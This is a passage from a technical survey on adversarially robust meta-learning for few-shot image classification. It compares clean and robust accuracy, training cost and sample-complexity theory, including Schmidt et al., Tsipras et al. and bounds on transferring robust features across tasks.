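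Finally, the corollary assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum over $B(x)$. This is realistic if the attacker chooses from a short list of prepared transformations, because the learner can try them all. For changes to pixel values, training relies on PGD, which may find a different local maximum after a tiny change in $u$. The loss that the learner actually minimises can then jump, so it may be neither Lipschitz nor weakly convex, and the stability argument no longer applies.

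PGD also underestimates the robust loss on the training tasks. If the loss it found were always within $\tau$ of the true maximum, adding $\tau$ to the measured training loss would correct this part of the bound. For a deep network, finding a reliable $\tau$ requires a certificate for every attacked training image.

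## How much accuracy and how many examples does robustness cost?

Meta-learners that resist attacks are less accurate on clean photographs and take longer to train. Theory suggests that they may also need more examples. Goldblum and colleagues trained each learner twice, once normally and once with adversarial querying, so comparing the two versions shows the loss of accuracy directly. The table gives clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD after it.

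| Learner and data set | Ordinary, 1-shot, clean | Querying, 1-shot | Ordinary, 5-shot, clean | Querying, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, miniImageNet | 45.04% | 21.42% / 17.90% | 60.25% | 33.45% / 23.07% |
| ProtoNet, miniImageNet | 43.26% | 33.31% / 17.69% | 70.23% | 52.04% / 27.99% |
| R2-D2, miniImageNet | 55.22% | 37.91% / 20.59% | 73.02% | 57.87% / 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet, miniImageNet | 60.65% | 43.74% / 18.37% | 78.12% | 60.71% / 28.08% |
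| ProtoNet, CIFAR-FS | 59.56% | 42.33% / 26.48% | 79.66% | 63.53% / 40.11% |
| R2-D2, CIFAR-FS | 68.36% | 52.38% / 32.33% | 82.81% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet, CIFAR-FS | 70.99% | 53.27% / 30.74% | 84.11% | 71.07% / 43.79% |
| MAML, Omniglot | 91.50% | 91.11% / 88.72% | 97.12% | 97.27% / 95.85% |

On five-shot miniImageNet, R2-D2 loses about 15 points of clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy rises from zero to 31.52%. On photographs, ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet lose between 10 and 18 points, and MAML loses more than 20. Goldblum and colleagues point out that ordinary classifiers lose a similar amount, with the most robust ImageNet models of the time losing about 20 points.

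The loss is proportionally larger with one shot, because the model has less accuracy to begin with. On one-shot miniImageNet, ordinary R2-D2 is 35 percentage points more accurate than guessing, and adversarial querying cuts this margin by half. With five shots, it cuts the margin by 29%.

On Omniglot, making a model robust lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points with one shot and raises it slightly with five. The theory of how many examples robustness requires explains why handwritten characters are a special case.

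### Five robust examples for one ordinary example

In Goldblum and colleagues' results, making R2-D2 and MetaOptNet robust lowers their accuracy on clean images about as much as cutting the labelled examples from five per class to one. Robust R2-D2 with five shots reaches 57.87% on miniImageNet and 69.25% on CIFAR-FS, while ordinary R2-D2 with one shot reaches 55.22% and 68.36%. Robust MetaOptNet with five shots reaches 60.71% and 71.07%, compared with 60.65% and 70.99% for the ordinary version with one shot. Goldblum and colleagues report these accuracies but don't compare them across shots.

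ProtoNet fits this pattern less well, because its robust five-shot model beats its ordinary one-shot model by 8.8 points on miniImageNet and 4.0 on CIFAR-FS. If the ordinary model's accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of shots, it would need about 1.7 images per class on miniImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-FS to match the robust five-shot model. MAML's robust five-shot model, by contrast, is almost 12 points worse than its ordinary one-shot model.

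There is no reason to expect the same trade-off between robustness, accuracy and number of examples in every setting. The benchmark covers only two numbers of shots and one attack budget, and a milder robustness requirement reduces accuracy less. With a budget of 2/255 and some weight on clean queries, the robust MAML of Wang, Xu and colleagues lost only 2.7 points of one-shot clean accuracy. The comparison also doesn't show how many examples would raise robust accuracy to the level of clean accuracy. Going from one shot to five raised R2-D2's robust accuracy on miniImageNet by only 11 points.

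### Buying more robustness with clean accuracy

A developer who wants a different balance can change the loss on the query images. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, cover many of the options with one formula. For a query image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, the loss is

$$\ell(u; x, y) + \rho\,\big[\ell(u; x', y) - \ell(u; x, y)\big]$$

A weight of $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary training, $\rho = 1$ gives adversarial training, and $\rho = 1/2$ weights the clean and attacked images equally. TRADES replaces the bracketed term with its penalty for differing predictions.

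Goldblum and colleagues put the TRADES loss into the query step of R2-D2 and tried three weights. These are the five-shot results, with clean accuracy before the stroke:

| Query loss | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 57.87% / 31.52% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 56.02% / 30.96% | 66.29% / 45.59% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 51.51% / 32.30% | 61.41% / 46.54% |
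| TRADES, weight 6 | 34.29% / 22.04% | 58.32% / 45.89% |

Compared with adversarial querying, a weight of 3 raises robust accuracy on miniImageNet by 0.8 points but lowers clean accuracy by 6.4. On CIFAR-FS, it raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.8. Robustness gains of that size are close to the usual variation between runs on this benchmark.

With a weight of 6, both clean and robust accuracy fall. This can happen because a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has a penalty of zero, so a very large weight pushes the network towards stable but uninformative predictions. Such predictions lower clean accuracy, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

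The collapse on miniImageNet may not be real, however. Its figures nearly match the one-shot result for the same weight (34.27% and 22.00%), so they may be in the wrong row. On CIFAR-FS the same step lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points and robust accuracy by only 0.7. Compared with adversarial querying, a weight of 6 with one shot raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points on miniImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-FS, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 and 8.0 points, respectively.

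### Computing time

An ordinary update of $w$ takes one forward and one backward pass over the query images. Each PGD step adds one more of each, so adversarial querying with $k$ attack steps takes $k + 1$ forward and $k + 1$ backward passes.

Goldblum and colleagues measured the training time on four consumer graphics cards. The last two columns show their figures multiplied by 60, the number of epochs they trained for.

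| Learner | Hours per epoch, ordinary | Hours per epoch, querying | Ratio | Full training, ordinary | Full training, querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 0.047 | 0.065 | 1.4 | 2.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| R2-D2 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 2.7 | 4.0 hours | 10.9 hours |
| MetaOptNet | 0.326 | 1.543 | 4.7 | 19.5 hours | 92.6 hours |

Goldblum and colleagues used seven attack steps for their whole-class models, which would make the factor $k + 1$ equal to eight. The measured ratios are lower, probably because the factor applies only to passes over query images, while each image is still loaded once and each support set adapted to once. The attack also stops early on any image that the model already gets wrong. MetaOptNet has the largest network, so passes through it take up more of the total time, which would explain its higher ratio.

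All of this extra computation happens during training. Afterwards, the robust learner adapts to clean support images exactly as fast as an ordinary one. A method that also attacks the support images adapts more slowly. If MAML takes ten adaptation steps and runs seven attack steps before each one, a new task requires 80 passes over the support images instead of ten.

### Why robust classification can need more examples

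Money can buy computing time, but few-shot learning exists because examples are scarce. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that robustness can raise the number of examples needed even in a very simple problem with a single task. An input has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

where $g$ is standard normal noise in every coordinate. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over its $n$ examples, which gives a weight vector $w$, and labels a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

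For clean inputs, one example can be enough even if the noise $\sigma$ in each coordinate is much larger than the signal. The signal adds up over the $d$ coordinates to a margin of about $d$, while the noise partly cancels, leaving only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, so the classifier works as long as $\sigma$ is well below $d^{1/4}$.

An attacker can lower the margin by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, and in this sum nothing cancels. Each weight is $\theta_i$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the sum can be as large as about $d\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/n}$. The margin of $d$ survives if

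$$\epsilon\sqrt{1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} < 1, \qquad \text{or, for small } \epsilon, \text{ roughly} \qquad n > \epsilon^2\sigma^2$$

When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, the largest noise at which one clean example is enough for accuracy on clean inputs, robustness requires on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. The extra examples reduce the noise in the learner's weights, which does little harm on clean inputs but lets an attacker's perturbation change the output more.

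Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging works with a number of examples of this order, and that no learner does better than guessing if $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. The second proof uses the best estimate of $\theta$ that can be made from the examples. If no coordinate of this estimate is larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The examples then give no way to tell the two classes apart, so any classifier is wrong half of the time.

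### The theorem in 3,072 dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. With the constants in Schmidt and colleagues' appendix, one example is enough for a robust error of at most 1% if the budget $\epsilon$ is at most 0.034. For larger budgets, up to 1/4, $64\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, which is 222 at $\epsilon = 1/4$. These budgets are in the model's units, where a typical coordinate of $\theta$ is 1, and don't correspond to pixel budgets such as 8/255.

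The jump from 1 to 222 comes from a loose bound and overstates how many more examples robustness requires. These constants require $\sigma$ to be at most $d^{1/4}/32$, which is 0.23 here. At that noise level, a single example is enough to recover the sign of almost every coordinate of $\theta$. A more exact theorem in the same appendix guarantees a robust error of 1% from one example for any $\epsilon$ up to about 0.33.

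The lower bound is uninformative at this size too. With the same noise and $\epsilon = 1/4$, it requires only that the learner have at least 0.0001 examples. The dimension would have to reach about 16 trillion before the bound ruled out learning from one example.

A gap does appear in 3,072 dimensions if there is more noise. Schmidt and colleagues don't calculate this case, but the error of the averaging rule follows from the normal distribution. Suppose that every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and that $\sigma = 4.83$, the level at which one example gives a clean error of about 1%. At $\epsilon = 1/4$, the typical robust error is then:

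| Examples | Robust error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The averaging rule thus needs five examples to do as well on attacked inputs as it does on clean inputs with one. This ratio happens to match the few-shot results, but a different $\epsilon$ would give a different number. The calculation covers only the averaging rule, and another learner might need fewer examples. A meta-learner also starts each task with features learned from its training tasks, rather than with raw pixels.

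Tests on real images also suggest that robustness takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of image datasets, including one with more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On the house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted nearly all of the attacked training images, but on new images its robust accuracy was only 47%, while its clean accuracy was about 87%.

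### Why handwriting is cheap

Robustness does not require extra examples for every kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly $+1$ or $-1$, each slightly more likely than not to agree with the input's class. One example is again enough to classify clean inputs, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with $\epsilon < 1$, so one example is enough for attacked inputs too.

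Scans of handwritten digits and Omniglot characters are almost black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues made the first layer of a digit-recognition network round each pixel to black or white, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 photographs. Omniglot's nearly black-and-white images probably explain why MAML became robust on it without losing clean accuracy, which is a good reason not to expect the same for photographs.

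### The number of pixels in generalization bounds

A different line of theory asks how many examples a whole class of models needs, rather than one learning rule. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, measure how well the models in a class can fit random signs:

$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

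where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip. A class that can match random signs can also fit noise in the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap of every model in the class is at most $2\mathfrak{R}$ plus a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $\mathfrak{R}$ is computed for the losses of the models.

For linear classifiers, an attack replaces the margin $y\,w \cdot x$ with $y\,w \cdot x - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. The sum of the $n$ random signs is typically of size $\sqrt n$, so the new part can raise $\mathfrak{R}$ by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt n$ times the largest possible sum of absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of $w$ is at most $W$, this sum can reach $W\sqrt d$, and

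$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathfrak{R} + \epsilon W\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett prove that this can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The extra term doesn't depend on the number of coordinates only if the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited to $W$. For a miniImageNet photograph with $\epsilon = 8/255$, $W = 1$ and $n = 25$, the extra term is 0.91 with a limit on the length of $w$ and 0.006 with a limit on the sum.

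The clean term also grows with $d$, at least for photographs, because it is proportional to the length of the inputs. A photograph with typical pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about $0.5\sqrt d$, so the attack term is less than a tenth of the clean term, however many pixels there are. The attack term dominates only if the inputs stay short as $d$ grows. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett acknowledge that the comparison depends on the data distribution.

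They prove a similar lower bound for neural networks, also with a term of order $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. In experiments with 1,000 images of handwritten digits, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights reduced the robust generalization error of linear classifiers, and the gap grew with the dimension, consistent with the theory. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) later gave the exact conditions under which the extra dimension term appears for linear classifiers.

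In the stability bound for robust meta-learning, the number of pixels does not multiply $1/n$ directly, but it can affect the bound through the slope limit $G$. None of the last layers that Goldblum and colleagues tested limits the sum of absolute weights. Ridge regression and support vector machines both penalise the squared length of the weight vector instead.

### Must a robust model be less accurate?

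More data would solve the problem in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a classifier that knows $\theta$ is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem where no amount of data helps. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

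Together, the weak features predict the class better than the strong one does. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\eta = 0.054$, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.108, which is too small to flip the strong feature, can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they all point to the wrong class.

A classifier must therefore choose which features to trust when they disagree. Let $a$ be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and $b$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, averaged over the two labels. An attacked positive input with $x_1 = +1$ has the same distribution as a clean negative input with a wrong strong feature. Answering "positive" is correct for the attacked input and an error for the clean one. Applying this to every case gives

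$$\text{clean error} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le p\,b + (1-p)\,a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. The classifier with the best clean accuracy is therefore fragile, and making it robust lowers that accuracy.

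Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. It did so on small subsets of handwritten digits, because the attacked copies acted as extra training data. The effect was weaker on photographs and disappeared as the training set grew. Few-shot learners, however, have few examples only during adaptation. Their meta-training on miniImageNet draws on 38,400 photographs, and even with one shot the clean accuracy of all four learners fell by 10 points or more.

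### The case against a built-in trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of real photographs do not overlap as the two classes in this example do. If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest possible unattacked input is perfect for every attack budget below $r$. This works because an attacked input is less than $r$ away from its own class and more than $r$ away from every other.

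Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image data sets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure used for the attack.

| Data set | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
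| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed from the house numbers and Restricted ImageNet. Test images are also far enough from training images of other classes.

This shows that a robust and accurate classifier for these images exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class. This measure also easily produces large distances between classes, because two photographs are far apart if a single pixel differs strongly, even when both show the same animal. As Yang and colleagues note, a finite data set can't rule out closer pairs in the full distribution.

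The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether some of the useful evidence in photographs is so faint that an attacker can reverse it. Tsipras and colleagues add that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may get part of their accuracy from such evidence and lose that accuracy when trained for robustness.

Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. Adversarial training and TRADES gave the smoothest and most robust networks in their experiments, but these networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalization and emphasizes the amount of training data.

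Few-shot results support part of this argument. With a ResNet-12 on five-shot miniImageNet, the whole-class method of Dong, Wang and colleagues matched adversarial querying's clean accuracy of about 64.5%, and its robust accuracy was 20 points higher. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues measured is therefore due at least partly to their method. But that clean accuracy is still well below the 78.12% of an ordinary MetaOptNet, and no few-shot method discussed so far has closed the gap.

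*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) is a theoretical study of simple cases in which a perturbation alters each test input. If the perturbation changes more than half of a model's answers, higher clean accuracy means lower accuracy on the altered inputs. This result applies to noise that can make wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong. It does not carry over directly to an attacker who knows the label, because such an attacker never corrects a mistake.

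In 2025, Wang, Mo and colleagues still described a significant loss of clean accuracy as a main limitation of adversarial training for ordinary classifiers. Their remedy, which borrows from meta-learning, trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, each with its own settings. A third network keeps a slowly moving average of a mixture of the two, and after an initial phase both copies periodically restart from it. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods. The method's "tasks" are clean and attacked versions of the same classification problem, so it does not yet address learning new classes from only a few examples.

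## Can many training tasks make up for few examples per task?

If robustness requires more labelled examples than a new task provides, stability bounds give little reason to expect that other tasks can supply the rest. For a convex robust loss and exact adaptation, the bound on the average gap is $2G^2/(\lambda m) + 2G^2/(\lambda n)$, where $m$ is the number of training tasks and $n$ is the number of examples per task. More tasks shrink only the first term. With $G = 1$, 25 examples and $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$, which Wang and Arora mention as a typical choice, the bound is $10/m + 0.4$. This is 0.41 for 1,000 tasks and 0.40 for a million. Corollary 5.3 contains the same two terms.

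Scoring each adapted model on separate query images removes the $1/n$ term from the gap, but a model fitted to 25 examples still performs worse than the best model for its task. Robust R2-D2 learned from the same 64 miniImageNet classes whether it was given one shot or five, but its robust accuracy was 11 points higher with five. Some examples of the new task will always be necessary, though training on other tasks may reduce how much the model has to learn from them.

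### A shared starting point or shared features

Proximal meta-learning uses training tasks to learn a starting point for new tasks, which is useful if the best models for different tasks lie close together. But suppose that for every task whose best weight vector is $v$, there is an equally likely task whose best weight vector is $-v$. The best starting point is then zero, so the learner gains nothing from its training tasks, however many there are.

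Those tasks may still rely on the same few features of an image. A learner can exploit this with a predictor of the form $f(h(x))$, as in R2-D2, where $h$ turns $d$ pixel values into $k$ features and $f$ is a small head fitted to each task. Let $N$ be the number of labelled examples in each training task and $n$ the number in the new task, which can be smaller.

For clean inputs, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, bound the excess risk on a new task by a quantity of order

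$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H) + m\,C(\mathcal F)}{mN}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{n}}$$

up to logarithms. $C(\mathcal H)$ and $C(\mathcal F)$ measure how rich the classes of possible feature extractors and heads are. All $mN$ training examples help to learn the extractor, which is the expensive part, and the new task has to teach only the head. But each training task also needs a head of its own, which leaves a term $C(\mathcal F)/N$ that more tasks do not reduce.

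The bound requires *task diversity*, meaning that the training tasks must together depend on every feature the new task needs. If all training tasks can be solved by colour, the extractor may discard shape, and the learner then fails on a new task that depends on shape, no matter how many tasks it trained on. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) reports that diversity is harder to obtain when the task-specific part is more complex. This gives learners that refit only a last layer an advantage over MAML.

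### One example and a thousand other tasks

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows how much shared features can do. Give each task $j$ its own signal $\theta_j$, keep the noise level $\sigma$, and suppose that every $\theta_j$ lies in the same unknown subspace of $r$ dimensions, so $\theta_j = Ba_j$ for a matrix $B$ with $r$ orthonormal columns. For each training task, the learner averages $y_i x_i$ over the $N$ examples, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta_j$. Over many tasks,

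$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\theta_j\hat\theta_j^\top\big] = B\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_ja_j^\top\big]B^\top + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}I$$

The noise adds the same amount in every direction, so the $r$ directions with the largest values still span the subspace. With enough tasks, the learner finds the subspace even if each task has a single example, provided the tasks vary in all $r$ directions, which is the diversity condition in this model.

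With $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 4.83$ and a budget of 1/4, a learner that starts from scratch with one example has a robust error of 49%. Given a ten-dimensional subspace that contains $\theta$, the learner can project the example onto that subspace. This removes the noise in the other 3,062 directions and lowers the typical noise per coordinate of the weight vector from 4.83 to 0.28. The share of the average margin that the attacker can remove falls from 98% to about a quarter, and the robust error falls to practically zero.

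The learner doesn't need to know the subspace exactly. If the $\theta_j$ spread evenly over the ten directions, a standard result on noisy covariance matrices implies that 1,000 training tasks with one example each are enough for the estimated subspace to keep about 80% of the squared length of $\theta$. The robust error on a new task with one example is then still far below 0.1%. In this model, other tasks supply the extra data that robustness requires.

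### The two kinds of bound as tasks are added

We can compare the bounds directly in the same model, here for clean inputs with $n = N = 25$ and $r = 10$. The loss is $-y\,w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ with $\|w\| \le 1$, so the best classifier has risk −1 and guessing has risk 0. A classifier with an excess risk of 1 is no better than guessing.

For proximal meta-learning, assume again that opposite tasks are equally likely. The best start is then zero, which lies at distance 1 from every task's best model. The slope limit $G$ is about 4.9, so the earlier bound $2G\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the best models rather than the noise, is about 1.97 for any $m$.

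For shared features, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, give a bound for exactly this kind of linear model. Rescaled to the noise level here, with hidden constants and logarithms left out, it is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}}}_{0.055} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt N}}_{0.174} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma r}{\sqrt{mN}}}_{9.66/\sqrt m}$$

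| Training tasks | Shared starting point | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.97 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1.97 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.97 | 0.24 |

Neither bound falls to zero, but with shared features the new task's own term depends on ten directions instead of 3,072. The 0.174 term comes from having few examples in each training task. Deng and colleagues can drop it because they require $N$ to exceed a multiple of $rn$, which means at least 250 examples here if that multiple is one. The covariance argument above suggests that the term is an artifact of the proof when noise is equal in all directions. The stability bound is better if the best models lie close together.

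Some attacks hardly change this comparison. If the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of less than $\theta$, the attack adds the same constant to the loss of every unit-length classifier, so each classifier's excess risk stays the same. A box attack instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which differs between classifiers.

### A bound for robust features

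Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, prove a bound for box attacks and many others. It allows nonlinear extractors such as neural networks. Their learner works in two stages:

1. Train one extractor $h$ and a separate head for each of the $m$ training tasks, minimising the average robust loss.
2. Freeze $h$ and fit a new head to the $n$ examples of the new task, again with the robust loss.

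They also need a robust version of task diversity. For an extractor $h'$, let $\Delta_{\mathrm{new}}(h')$ be the robust risk on the new task with the best head for $h'$, minus the risk with the ideal extractor and head. Let $\Delta_{\mathrm{train}}(h')$ be the same difference averaged over the training tasks. The tasks are diverse if, for every $h'$,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{new}}(h') \le \frac{1}{\nu}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{train}}(h') + \zeta$$

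An extractor that is almost ideal for the training tasks under attack must therefore be nearly as good for the new one. A small $\nu$ means that little damage on the training tasks can hide a lot of damage on the new task, and $\zeta$ allows for some mismatch that no training task reveals. For a bounded loss with limited slope, the excess robust risk is then, up to logarithms and constants, at most

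$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(\mathcal F)}{N} + \frac{d\,C(\mathcal H)}{mN}} + \sqrt{\frac{k\,C(\mathcal F)}{n}} + \zeta$$

The terms match those of the clean bound, except for the factors $d$ and $k$, which come from the attack. To handle the maximum over attacked inputs, Watkins and colleagues replace the infinitely many inputs the attacker could choose with a fine grid. The number of points in a $d$-dimensional grid is exponential in $d$, and the bound depends on the square root of that number's logarithm, which gives $\sqrt d$. In the second stage the extractor is frozen, so the attack only moves a vector of $k$ features, and a grid in $k$ dimensions is enough. The number of pixels therefore affects how much data is needed from the training tasks, but the number of examples needed from the new task grows only with the number of features.

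The bound depends on the size of the attack only through a logarithm, whereas Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers has a term proportional to $\epsilon$. For smooth losses, a second theorem improves the rates from $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt{mN}$ to $1/n$ and $1/(mN)$ if some predictor has zero robust loss on every task.

For a linear extractor and linear heads, Watkins and colleagues take $C(\mathcal F)$ to be of order $k$ and $C(\mathcal H)$ of order $dk^2$. The rate is then

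$$\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}} + \frac{dk}{\sqrt{mN}} + \frac{k}{\sqrt n}$$

when $\nu = 1$ and $\zeta = 0$. A miniImageNet photograph has $d = 21{,}168$. With only five features and 25 examples of the new task, the last term is already 1, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. The first term is 65 for $N = 25$, and still 5.9 if every training task uses all 3,000 photographs of its five classes. Adding tasks does not lower it. Getting the middle term below 0.1 would take more than a trillion training examples.

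Watkins and colleagues believe that the first term is an artefact of a general inequality in their proof. Without it, the bound would support the idea that training tasks can provide most of the robustness, but it would still be far too loose to predict the accuracy of a few-shot learner.

### Which assumptions fail for photographs

Some of the theorem's conditions suit images. Watkins and colleagues require that an attacked input remain a valid input, which any altered photograph with legal pixel values does. Other conditions fail in the usual benchmarks:

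- All tasks must draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in the labels. A few-shot task instead draws photographs of its own five classes, and the classes used for testing never appear in training.
- The examples must be independent. All the tasks from miniImageNet reuse the same 38,400 training photographs, so $mN$ can grow without adding any new data.
- As in Corollary 5.3, the learner must find the exact worst-case loss and adapt to attacked examples, which adversarial querying with PGD does not do.

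Diversity is harder to check because it depends on the new task. In a linear model, the averages of 64 classes differ from one another in at most 63 independent directions. There are 7.6 million ways to choose five of those classes, but these combinations add no new directions. If a new class differs from its neighbours in a direction outside these, only new training classes would help.

### Does adversarial training find better features?

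Deng and colleagues use the linear model to study whether attacks during training improve the shared features. They compare two learners, one trained on clean inputs and the other on attacked inputs. Each learner fits a unit-length classifier to each training task, stacks the classifiers and keeps the $r$ main directions. Both then fit the new head to clean examples, and the 2021 preprint measures clean risk, not robust risk.

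When the attack has Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the robust classifier for a task points in the direction of the estimated class mean, as it would without an attack, unless that mean is shorter than $\epsilon$, in which case the classifier is zero. Adversarial training therefore learns the subspace only from easy tasks, whose classes are far apart and whose means are less noisy relative to their length. If the easy tasks have means longer by a factor $\alpha$, the error in the subspace falls by the same factor.

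This gain requires a budget large enough to erase the hard tasks, which is much larger than a change too small to see. The gain also depends on comparing against a clean learner that scales every classifier to length 1, which discards the information about which tasks are easy. If that learner kept the estimated means at their original lengths, the easy tasks would dominate without any attack.

A box attack also moves every coordinate of the estimated mean towards zero by $\epsilon$ and sets the small ones to exactly zero, which removes noise from irrelevant coordinates. If only about $s$ coordinates matter in each task, the factor $\sqrt d$ in the subspace error becomes $s$, up to logarithms. For a miniImageNet photograph, $\sqrt d$ is about 145, so this helps only if far fewer than 145 of the 21,168 coordinates matter. Deng and colleagues argue that natural images become sparse after a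 suitable transformation, but a box around the pixel values is generally no longer a box after that transformation.

Their experiments support the conclusion better than the mechanism. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10% of ImageNet and refitted its last layer to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial training on ImageNet raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. The tests did not include adversarial attacks on the new tasks, so they show better transfer but not better robustness.

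### How far the features limit robustness

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, study what the attack can still do once the extractor is frozen. For a linear head $W$ and $q$ test images, the average increase in loss satisfies

$$\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell(Wh(x'), y_i) - \ell(Wh(x_i), y_i)\Big] \le C\,\|W\|_*\;\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\max_{x' \in B(x_i)}\|h(x') - h(x_i)\|$$

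The last average is the extractor's *sensitivity*, or how far an attack can move the features. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $C = 2$ and $\|W\|_*$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The inequality holds regardless of how the extractor was trained or how similar the tasks are.

A second result concerns single images. The predicted label $y$ cannot change if the attack moves the features by less than

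$$\min_{j \ne y}\frac{(Wh(x))_y - (Wh(x))_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|}$$

The margin is the distance from an input's features to the nearest decision boundary. Better training tasks can reduce how far the features move, but the few examples of the new task determine where the boundaries lie.

Nern and colleagues measured both sides of the first inequality for two adversarially trained extractors, one from CIFAR-100 and one from ImageNet. They fitted linear heads to three other data sets:

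| New data set | Sensitivity, CIFAR-100 extractor | Added loss | Sensitivity, ImageNet extractor | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 15.7 | 4.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 53.2 | 9.40 |
| Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 2.75 | 0.14 |

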